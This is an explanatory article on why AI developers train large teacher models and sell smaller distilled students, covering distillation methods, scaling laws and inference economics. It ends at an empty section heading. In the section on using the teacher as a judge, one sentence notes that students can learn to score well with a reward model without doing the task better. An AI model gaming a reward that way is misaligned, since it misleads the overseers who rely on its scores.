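# Unreleased teacher models: the gap between the largest models AI developers train and the models they release

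## What teacher and student models are, and three gaps to keep apart

Companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often train one large model and use it to improve smaller ones that cost less to run. They mainly sell the smaller models. They may release the large one months later, offer it only to a few chosen customers, or keep it internal permanently. Outsiders who want to know how fast AI is improving therefore work mostly from models that are not the largest their makers have trained, and sometimes not the most capable.

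### How developers build a language model

A language model continues text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Its parameters are numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Ege Erdil's 2024 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, gives 117 million parameters for OpenAI's GPT-1, 175 billion for GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure comes from outside OpenAI, which did not disclose the model's size. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. The number of these active parameters largely determines how much a model costs to run.

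Training begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as a maths problem with a checkable answer, and earns a reward for good results. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

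Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining, it is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, so doubling either one roughly doubles the compute. Among the models trained with the most compute, the number has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives GPT-5 a lower figure on this basis, although OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it when experiments are included. Similarly, if a large model helped train a small one, the small model's figure would not include the compute used to train the large one.

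A scaling law describes how a language model's error changes with its size, data and compute. As *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) summarises the finding, the error typically falls as a power law when all three increase. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion, so each further cut takes ten times as much compute as the one before. If that proportion were 10% (an invented figure), an error of 100 would fall to 90 with ten times the compute, to 81 with a hundred times and to about 73 with a thousand times.

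Scaling laws are a little weaker than the word "law" suggests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called them "empirical regularities" that he would bet on without being certain. They also describe only a model's error at predicting text, not how much better it becomes at writing software or answering a lawyer's question when that error drops by a tenth.

### Teachers and students

A teacher model is one whose outputs or judgements developers use to train another model, the student, which is usually smaller. The teacher may write training text for the student, which is called synthetic data because a model wrote it rather than people. The teacher may also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs, either its full probabilities or just the text it writes, is called distillation. According to Quanta Magazine's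 *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, the idea dates from a 2015 paper by three Google researchers who wanted to compress a cumbersome collection of models into a single one. Companies now routinely distil their own models, and Google, OpenAI and Amazon offer distillation as a service.

Teacher models are common, but a teacher that its owner does not sell needs explaining. The plainest reason is running cost, since a small model that has picked up most of a large one's ability is the better product. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports other reasons, drawn from interviews with 25 AI researchers about models good enough to speed up AI research. In 12 interviews, researchers expected companies to hold such models back to keep an edge over competitors. In ten, they pointed to scarce compute,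 since a chip that serves customers cannot run experiments at the same time. In six, they pointed to the danger of the capability spreading, for instance through rivals who train on the model's outputs. One doctoral student, speaking as an outsider to the laboratories, expected a company to train a base model, withhold it and distil it into the cheaper models it sells.

Companies also face financial pressure to release their models. Money came up in ten interviews, and one participant, a startup founder, said that "holding a model back is expensive" because the companies must keep showing investors growing revenue. This gives outsiders some reason to doubt that a company would hold back an exceptional model for long if it could afford to serve it. Safety concerns complicate that inference. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear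 unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies worry about releasing the models they have.

### Size gap, release lag, capability gap

The claim that a company has "something bigger inside" can mean three different things. The size gap is the difference in parameters or training compute between a developer's largest trained model and its largest released one. The release lag is the time between a model becoming usable inside the company and its public release. For GPT-4 it was six months, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the developer's best internal model and its best public one on a given date.

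A hypothetical example shows how these gaps differ. A developer finishes training a very large model, Elm, and uses it to write training text for a much smaller one, Birch, which the company sells. It later trains Birch much further with reinforcement learning and calls the result Ash.

| Model | Parameters | Usable inside the company | On sale | Score on a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 5 trillion | January | never | 60 |
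| Birch | 500 billion | April | May | 62 |
| Ash | 500 billion | August | November | 75 |

On 1 September the size gap is tenfold, because Elm has ten times as many parameters as Birch, the public model. The capability gap is 13 points. Elm doesn't affect it, because the best internal model is Ash, which is newer and better than Birch but no larger. Ash's release lag will be three months, though nobody outside the developer can know that until November. When Ash goes on sale, the capability gap closes but the size gap remains tenfold.

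An outsider who hears in September that the company has a far better model in house can't conclude that larger models still bring gains, because reinforcement learning made the difference. Elm is ten times the size of Birch and scores two points lower, but that doesn't show that size brings nothing, because Birch learned from Elm and might have scored 50 without it. The fair comparison is between Elm and a small model that no large model has taught, and outsiders seldom have such a model.

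Real models can also differ greatly in size but have similar ability. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had 540 billion parameters. Scientific American reports that by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion parameters had matched it.

The lag between internal and public models should also be kept separate from the gap in capability, because the same delay can mean a small difference in ability or a very large one. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and forecasts what that would mean if progress accelerates. In the forecast, the best internal model in June 2028 makes software research 2.8 times faster, and a model three months older makes it about 2 times faster. By February 2029 the figures are 84 and 9. These numbers are speculative,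 but a constant lag in months does become a growing gap in ability whenever progress speeds up.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines an internally deployed model as any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research or writing training data, even if the public can also use it. An unreleased model is one that outsiders cannot access at all. A teacher may be either, and many teachers are sold to the public.

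### The dispute of late 2024

What can the public conclude about whether larger models still bring gains if it sees mainly smaller ones? This question became prominent in November 2024, when the leading companies had spent most of a year improving their small and mid-sized models without replacing their largest ones. Erdil estimated that the best models on sale were probably about a tenth of GPT-4's size.

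The Information, a technology news site, reported that improvement in OpenAI's GPT models was slowing and that the company was changing its strategy. Within days, a Bloomberg report republished by TechCentral said that costly new models from Google and Anthropic were also falling short of their makers' hopes. In *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, had told them on the record that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

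The companies disagreed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall", and an Anthropic spokesperson said "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws". *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) quotes both remarks and points out that everyone involved had a stake. The large companies had bet on continuing progress, and a slowdown could frighten their investors. Sutskever had just founded a rival that had far less computing power and would benefit if computing power mattered less.

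In December the analyst firm SemiAnalysis offered another explanation for one of the missing models. It wrote that Anthropic had trained its new large model successfully and was keeping it as a teacher for a smaller one. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* replied that this came closer to confirming the earlier reports than to refuting them. Both sides agreed that the model existed and that Anthropic had not released it. They differed only over the reason, and both reasons could be true. The article argued that if the model had been dramatically better, Anthropic would have sold it at a high price, much as OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for its strongest offering.

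That is a good argument against a spectacular hidden model, but a weaker one against scaling laws, which do not predict spectacular gains. Under the invented law above, ten times the compute reduces error by a tenth, and a model with that improvement could be a poor product and still a useful teacher. The disappointment also depends on what people had expected. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, thought after talking with staff at OpenAI and Anthropic that their expectations had been extremely high.

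A year later another explanation for the lack of larger models had gained ground: perhaps no developer yet had enough chips to spare for training them. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, the next step on the old trend, would have needed at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI owned around 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. If so, the lack of larger models is weak evidence about whether they would have been better.

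More recent debate concerns what companies may do with the models they hold back. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, at first of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, also wants the model to be publicly available throughout the wait.

### Stated, reported, inferred

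Little is publicly known about how companies develop their most advanced models, and Bengio and colleagues find that the least is known about systems used only inside the companies. The available information comes in three grades.

The developer has stated some facts in a paper, in a model's documentation or in a remark on the record. These statements are the best evidence that a model exists or that it taught another. They are weaker evidence of motives, and their wording needs close reading. For example, the Anthropic spokesperson's on-the-record sentence about scaling laws does not mention how any particular model performed.

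Journalists or analysts have reported other claims from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's account of OpenAI's disappointing model relied on two such people. Readers cannot check these sources, who may know only their own part of a company. Similar accounts from several newsrooms, as in November 2024, are stronger evidence, though an outsider cannot tell whether the newsrooms spoke to the same people. The strength of the evidence also depends on what the sources could know. The two dozen people behind Mills's report are strong evidence of what employees fear, but no evidence of how large the models are.

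Outsiders have inferred the rest, and Erdil's work on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, shows how. Larger models are slower and more expensive to run. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil used speeds and prices in a model of chip costs to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, or about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate also depends on a guess about OpenAI's profit margin. More importantly here, the method can't be used on unreleased models, because they have no public price or speed.

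## How a large model is used to train a smaller one

The methods for training a student differ mainly in where the training text comes from and what the teacher adds to it. Developers often use more than one method on the same student.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | People, for the most part | A probability for every possible next token |
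| Training on the teacher's text | The teacher | The text itself |
| On-policy distillation | The student | A probability for each token the student wrote |
| Codistillation | People, for the most part | Probabilities, while the teacher is still in training |
| Teacher as judge | The student | One grade for a whole answer |

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

To predict the next token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss in ordinary pretraining depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If a document reads "she poured the tea into the cup", "mug" and "parliament" count as equally wrong. A good teacher would give "mug" a probability just below that of "cup", and a student trained on all of the teacher's probabilities can learn from this one sentence that "mug" is nearly as likely.

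*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) explains the idea with an example from image classification. A classifier will almost never mistake an image of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The relative probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers reflect how it generalises, and the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain that information.

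The difficulty is that these ratios sit among tiny numbers. A teacher might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Numbers so close to zero barely affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided every score s by a number T, the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities:

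probability of option i = exp(sᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here is the result for three options with scores 4, 2 and 0, next to the plain label:

| Score | Label | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The label identifies only the winner. The softened column also gives the winner's margin and the order of the others, in numbers large enough that the student's penalty for getting them wrong is noticeable. The T = 1 column holds the same information, since the differences between the scores can be calculated from it, but the higher temperature gives that information a noticeable effect on training. Because each example carries more information, Hinton and colleagues could often train the small model on much less data.

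The student minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

loss = (1 − λ) · CE(correct answer, q) + λ · T² · KL(p_T ‖ q_T)

q stands for the student's probabilities at temperature 1, and p_T and q_T for the teacher's and the student's at temperature T. CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary training error, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gave to the correct answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p_T · log(p_T/q_T) over all the options. It is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly and grows as they move apart. Hinton and colleagues used cross-entropy for this term too, which differs from the divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student. They got their best results with most of the weight on this term. Softening shrinks the term's effect on training by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies it by T² to compensate.

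"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested this method on recognising handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at temperature 20. In another test, the student's training images included no 3s. After one internal setting was corrected, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned about them only from the probabilities the teacher gave to 3 on images of other digits.

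The recipe is simpler for pretraining language models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a large controlled study led from Apple, that students performed best at temperature 1 and almost as well without the correct-answer term. They think the teacher's probabilities need no softening because ordinary text already has many valid continuations.

Matching probabilities is practical mainly for the teacher's owner, because the two models must share a vocabulary and the developer needs the teacher's complete output. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the probabilities for one position take up 129 kilobytes. Busbridge and colleagues estimate that storing them for a two-trillion-token collection would take about 260 petabytes. They found that keeping only the 128 most likely tokens, and giving some weight to the correct answer, worked just as well.

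### Training on text the teacher writes

Training on synthetic data needs only the teacher's answers to a set of prompts, so a rival with paid access to the teacher can do it as well as the owner can.

The method depends on a capable teacher. According to *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture from the online textbook RLHF Book, synthetic data became useful in the later stages of training only with GPT-4-class models, because GPT-3.5-Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 were too unreliable to write it.

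In its write-up *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines describes training an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to 400,000 prompts. The smaller model reached 60% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so each additional point took more prompts than the last. By extrapolation, 70% would have taken about two million prompts.

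The student may learn mostly method from such text. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), researchers trained small models on worked solutions that contained errors, then tested them on the same questions. A 4-billion-parameter model improved by 21.5 percentage points, compared with 23.3 for one trained on correct solutions. If it had only memorised the solutions, it would have repeated their errors.

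The main weakness of training on a teacher's text is that the student sees only situations the teacher gets into. A strong teacher rarely makes a silly mistake in the second line of a proof, so its text seldom shows how to recover from one. When the student makes such a mistake, it ends up in a situation its training rarely covered and is more likely to make another.

### Letting the student write and the teacher correct it

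On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on its own writing. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe a field that has since branched out to several teachers at once and to models that teach themselves, but the basic step is short. The student answers a prompt. The teacher reads the answer and computes, at each position, how likely it would have been to write the same token. The penalty for each token is

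log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the penalty is log 60, or about 4.1. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Its average over text the student generates is called the reverse KL divergence. The loss above uses forward KL, in which the two models' places are swapped.

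Thinking Machines illustrate the step with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A 4-billion-parameter student treated it as arithmetic. The 235-billion-parameter teacher penalised the words where the student first went wrong, but barely penalised the wrong final answer, since it followed from everything before it. The teacher only has to score the student's text, which takes much less computation than generating its own.

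The best-known result is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba's team started from one 8-billion-parameter student, already trained on a teacher's text, and continued its training in two ways:

| | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 42.0% | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

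Distillation gave the better student for a tenth of the chip time. Thinking Machines then raised their own student's AIME score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. They estimated a saving of about 9 times compared with more training on existing teacher text, and about 30 times if the teacher must first write the text. Both figures rest on the extrapolated two million prompts. According to a footnote, the team had planned to use a 32-billion-parameter teacher but used one of 8 billion, the same size as the student, because it worked slightly better.

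The teacher now usually seems to be the same size as the student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a July article on the site where developers share open models, finds that most leading developers who publish their methods use on-policy distillation to combine specialists. They use reinforcement learning to train copies of one model in different fields, such as mathematics and programming, then distil the copies into a single student of the same size. DeepSeek did this for its V4 model, and NVIDIA used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A teacher can also be the student itself with a hint added to its prompt. So a company that distils its models doesn't necessarily have a larger one.

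There is some dispute over whether the student gains new ability or only becomes more reliable. The Qwen3 team measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 64 tries. On the 2024 AIME, distillation raised that share from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. The contest has 30 problems, so the difference is one problem.

*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports results for up to 1,024 tries, using a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. On one try at the 2024 AIME, distillation raised the student's score from 4.2% to 12.0%. By 64 tries the undistilled model was slightly ahead, and at 1,024 it had solved 70.0% of the problems, compared with 53.3% for the distilled model. Distillation let the student find answers it could already reach in fewer tries, but it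 lost the ability to find some others. Public tests usually score only one try or a few, so they measure the gain but not the loss.

### Training both models at once

In codistillation, the student trains alongside a teacher that is still being trained. The teacher has to compute its probabilities for every passage to train on it, so the student can use them without extra computation by the teacher. Meta used a version of this for its Llama 4 models in 2025.

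A student trained alongside its teacher copies a partly trained model for most of the run, and it receives nothing that the large model learns later, for example in reinforcement learning. Busbridge and colleagues trained their teachers before distilling from them, so they did not measure how much this harms the student. Their accounting does show the benefit, which is that a developer who saves the teacher's probabilities during its training does not have to compute them again.

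### The teacher as judge

In reinforcement learning, a program can grade an arithmetic answer, but a person or a model has to judge a summary or a piece of advice. Developers either have the teacher grade such responses directly or train a separate reward model to predict the grades that people or the teacher would give. RLHF Book says models became able to judge reliably with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

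A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer. A student that gets a sum wrong does not learn from the grade whether it misread the order of operations or made an arithmetic mistake. Students can also learn to score well with a reward model without doing the task any better. Thinking Machines argue that this can't happen in the same way with on-policy distillation, because a low penalty always means that the teacher would probably have written the same thing.

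A teacher used as a judge can grade a student with any design or vocabulary. It does not need to be able to do the task itself, since recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Of the methods here, judging depends least on the teacher being much better than the student.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Teachers cost money to train and to run, and a developer could spend that money on the student. Busbridge and colleagues set out to find which is better for pretraining. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, as teachers, as students and without any teacher. They then fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs, which it reproduces to within about 1%:

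L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's error (its cross-entropy on unseen text) and L_T is the teacher's. L₀ is the error the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. N is the student's parameter count, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters are fitted constants. The student's error is the teacher's error plus a shortfall. The last factor shrinks the shortfall for students that are larger or train on more tokens, and the factors before it increase the shortfall as the teacher improves. The teacher's size does not appear in the formula, so a small teacher trained on a lot of text and a large one trained on less are interchangeable if their errors are the same.

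The table uses the published constants to show what happens as the size ratio grows. It assumes a teacher of 7.75 billion parameters, with a calculated error of about 2.00, and 20 tokens of text per parameter for every model.

| Student's parameters | Teacher is larger by | Error with ordinary training | Error with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 billion | 2.8 times | 2.18 | 2.13 |
| 1 billion | 7.75 times | 2.37 | 2.28 |
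| 198 million | 39 times | 2.79 | 2.54 |

The smallest student gains the most from the teacher but still ends up furthest from it. Results vary in other model families. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) measured the gap in error between the teacher and a model of the student's size trained without a teacher. Distillation closed nearly nine-tenths of that gap in OLMo-2, about four-fifths in Qwen-3 and only about a sixth in Pythia.

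These comparisons leave out the compute the teacher uses. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much compute as having it read the token. Suppose that training the student on one token takes 3 units of compute and that the teacher is ten times larger. The teacher then uses 10 units to read the token and 30 to train on it. If both models train on the same amount of text, the project takes 43 units per token, enough to train the student alone on about fourteen times as much text. If the teacher already exists, the total is 13 units. If ten students share a new teacher whose probabilities the developer saved during its training, the total is 6 units for each student.

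Busbridge and colleagues ran the full version of this calculation for many budgets and student sizes. When the teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training up to a certain compute budget, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that budget, ordinary training catches up, because the student's size limits how good it can become and a teacher only helps it reach that limit with less compute. When a developer must train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is better at equal total compute until budgets become very large, at which point the two methods perform equally well.

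A company would waste compute if it trained a very large model only to distil one small model from it. Training the large model makes more sense if the company will distil several smaller models from it, or if the company planned to sell it and then decided not to, which may well be true of some unreleased teachers.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the models in the news. The largest model in the study is far smaller than their teachers, and its students scored close to chance on tests of mathematics and broad academic knowledge, so the law describes next-token error, not reasoning. The law also covers only the matching of probabilities during pretraining. On-policy distillation comes later in training and cut the Qwen3 team's chip time by nine-tenths, so the calculation could give a different result for that method.

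### What the student fails to inherit

When a large model is used to train a smaller one, rare facts are usually what gets lost. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026), a study from Meta AI and two American universities, He, Yen and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter student that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and continued its training with teachers of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. With every teacher and setting they tried, the student became better at reasoning but worse at recalling facts than one that continued without a teacher.

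The cause is that the teacher's predictions are confident on mathematics and instructions but much vaguer on general prose, where most facts are. He and colleagues sorted factual questions into fifths by the teacher's confidence. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the most confident fifth and 5% in the least confident. On the facts it still lacked, where the teacher was vaguest, distillation pushed the student toward the right answer only about half as hard as the plain text would have.

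Most of the loss in factual recall disappeared when the researchers used the teacher only for the tokens it was confident about and the plain text for the rest. Recall was then one percentage point lower than without a teacher, while reasoning scores were 71% higher. Moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall when it began at the start of pretraining.

The problem is sharper in on-policy distillation. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) built an artificial world that separated facts from skills. A "fact" was a table of random digits, which a model could know only by memorising it. A "skill" was the ability to combine table look-ups in a branching order, and the student had so far practised only simple chains. The student knew 20 of the 25 tables. One teacher knew the other five, and another had mastered branching.

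Averaged over four small models, students of the branching teacher solved 79.10% of problems with branching patterns they had never seen, compared with 0.72% for students whose teacher had nothing new to teach them. Students of the teacher with the extra tables correctly answered only 13.12% of simple questions about the tables. On real tests, the method raised mathematics scores by 6.47 percentage points but did not improve factual recall.

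Reverse KL is largely why the student learns fewer facts. Suppose, for illustration, that the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001. Forward KL weights each answer by the teacher's probability, so the right answer dominates the training loss. Reverse KL weights each answer by the student's probability, so the push toward the right answer is about a hundred times weaker, and the student mostly learns that its own guesses are poor. Tang and Yang recovered much of the factual learning by switching to forward KL.

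A student model can also be too small to benefit fully from this training. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes students of several sizes that learned to summarise court opinions from summaries written by one of two larger models. After training, all of them left out fewer important points, but the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, made more factual errors. Errors fell only in students with at least 1.7 billion parameters when they learned from one teacher, and at least 4 billion when they learned from the other.

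A reasoning test does not reveal which other abilities a student model failed to retain from its teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a position paper, criticises the common assumption that a student that matches its teacher's main score has also kept the teacher's other abilities. If a large unreleased model outperforms its public student mainly on obscure knowledge, the two could score about the same on the usual benchmarks.

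### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Past a certain point, improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and the formula above predicts it. For a student with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a student error of about 2.36 when the teacher's error is 2.3, 2.28 when it is 2.0, and 2.25 when it is 1.7. When the teacher's error falls to 1.5, the student's rises to 2.29. The last two figures are extrapolations, because those teachers would be better than any in the study, but Busbridge and colleagues saw the same reversal in their measurements.

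They also proved that this must happen in a simplified mathematical setting. For example, suppose the material to be learned has 25 equally important parts, and a teacher has a fixed total strength, measured as a sum of squares, to spread over the parts it covers. A teacher that covers nine parts can hold each at full strength. One that covers sixteen can hold each at only three-quarters strength, but it is still closer to the truth overall because it covers more. A student with room for only four parts copies them at full strength from the nine-part teacher but at three-quarters strength from the better one, because the better teacher uses part of its strength on parts the student can't represent.

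A student can also outperform its teacher. In the same study, students larger than their teacher overtook it when they had a moderate amount of text to train on, but fell back to its level with much more. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also reports pretraining students that match or beat their teachers on many tests. A released student may therefore be better than its unreleased teacher.

Later in training, the match between the two models matters as much as the teacher's score. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter student, which had already improved a great deal through reinforcement learning, from a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family that scored slightly higher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning and ended up at the same level as when they used its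 own earlier, much weaker version as the teacher. The two teachers had learned from similar data by the same recipe, so they were almost equivalent for the student. When Li and colleagues instead used a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had been through further reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter student from the same family improved substantially.

A teacher's solutions can also be too long for the student. The strongest reasoning models tend to write at length, but *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites earlier findings that small students learn better from short solutions than long ones, and that even a small share of very long solutions can sharply degrade their performance.

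Developers have ways around this. Li and colleagues fixed failing runs by first training the student on text the teacher had written, so that the two models wrote alike before the teacher began correcting the student. Others have stopped the teacher's training early or distilled in stages through models of intermediate size.

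## Why the smaller model is the one that gets sold

A developer that has distilled a large model into a smaller one usually sells the smaller model, because the developer pays for training once but pays for inference on every customer request.

### What training and serving cost

For each token it processes, a model multiplies every active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Inference therefore takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Training begins with the same forward pass and then needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic again. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, use the resulting rules of thumb:

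training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

serving compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens served

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) adds a term for attention, the step in which a model draws on the text so far. The term grows with the length of that text, so a token near the end of a long document takes more compute than one in a short chat.

Under the second formula, a model with a fifth of the active parameters costs about a fifth as much to serve. Anthropic's prices in late 2024 had a similar spread. Understanding AI lists them, per million output tokens, as $75 for the large Claude 3 Opus, $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku.

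### The Chinchilla rule

For several years, developers chose a model's size based on how best to spend a training budget and ignored the cost of serving. At first, they favoured very large models trained on little text for their size. GPT-3 and Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, had only one or two training tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the 2020 study behind this approach extrapolated from the early part of training runs, which made large models look better than they were.

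DeepMind's researchers corrected the rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). They trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that a developer with more compute should increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. This works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but 70 billion parameters and four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

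The rule gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget. A company with many customers instead needs to reach a given quality at the lowest total cost of training and serving.

### A break-even example

Suppose a developer expects to serve a trillion tokens a day and can train either a model that follows Chinchilla's recipe exactly or a much smaller one on 1,000 tokens per parameter.

| | 70 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters |
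|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Serving compute per day | 1.4 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^22 |
| Total after 7 days | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Total after 18 days | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| Total after a year | 5.2 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

At a trillion tokens a day, serving the larger model uses as much compute in about four days as training it did. The smaller model takes four times as much compute to train but saves 10^23 FLOP a day, so it has used less compute in total after about 18 days, and a third as much after a year. A trillion tokens a day is not a lot for a large company. Epoch AI reports Google's claim of about 1.2 billion tokens a second, or roughly 100 trillion a day. If Google served all of that with the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, inference would use more compute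 than training within an hour.

The comparison assumes that the two models are equally good. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for a model's error at predicting text, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and the other letters fitted constants:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The constants from Hoffmann and colleagues give an error of 1.94 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.90 for the smaller one, which would make the smaller model slightly better as well as cheaper. But they had mostly trained models on fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues refitted the formula to models trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and their constants give 1.99 for the larger model and 2.01 for the smaller. The two pairs of errors come from different text collections, so they can be compared only within each pair. With the second set of constants,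 the smaller model would need about 44 trillion tokens to match the larger one, and the break-even point would move from 18 days to about 47. Both calculations are extrapolations, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to about 16 billion parameters and Sardana and colleagues to models of up to 6 billion.

The example also treats every FLOP as equally expensive. A chip typically achieves 40 to 60% of its maximum arithmetic speed during training, but this can fall to about 1% when a model writes output, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for the parameters to be fetched from memory for each new token. In one of Sardana and colleagues' cases, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model that served two trillion tokens over its lifetime used only 1.3% more compute than the best alternative of equal quality, but cost 36% more. The break-even point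 therefore comes sooner when counting chip time instead of FLOP. Storing the parameters in fewer bits for serving delays it, because each operation becomes cheaper.

Serving many customers at once spreads the cost of fetching the parameters. In Epoch AI's example, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips runs Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with about a trillion parameters. The rack reads 500 gigabytes of parameters at each step of writing, whether it is serving one customer or 800. The cost per token keeps falting until about 870 customers share the rack, when arithmetic becomes the limit, but each customer's text arrives more slowly as others join. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates this trade-off between cost and speed for several popular models. A smaller model is both cheaper and faster to run, and someone waiting for a reply may notice the speed more than the price.

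### Overtraining

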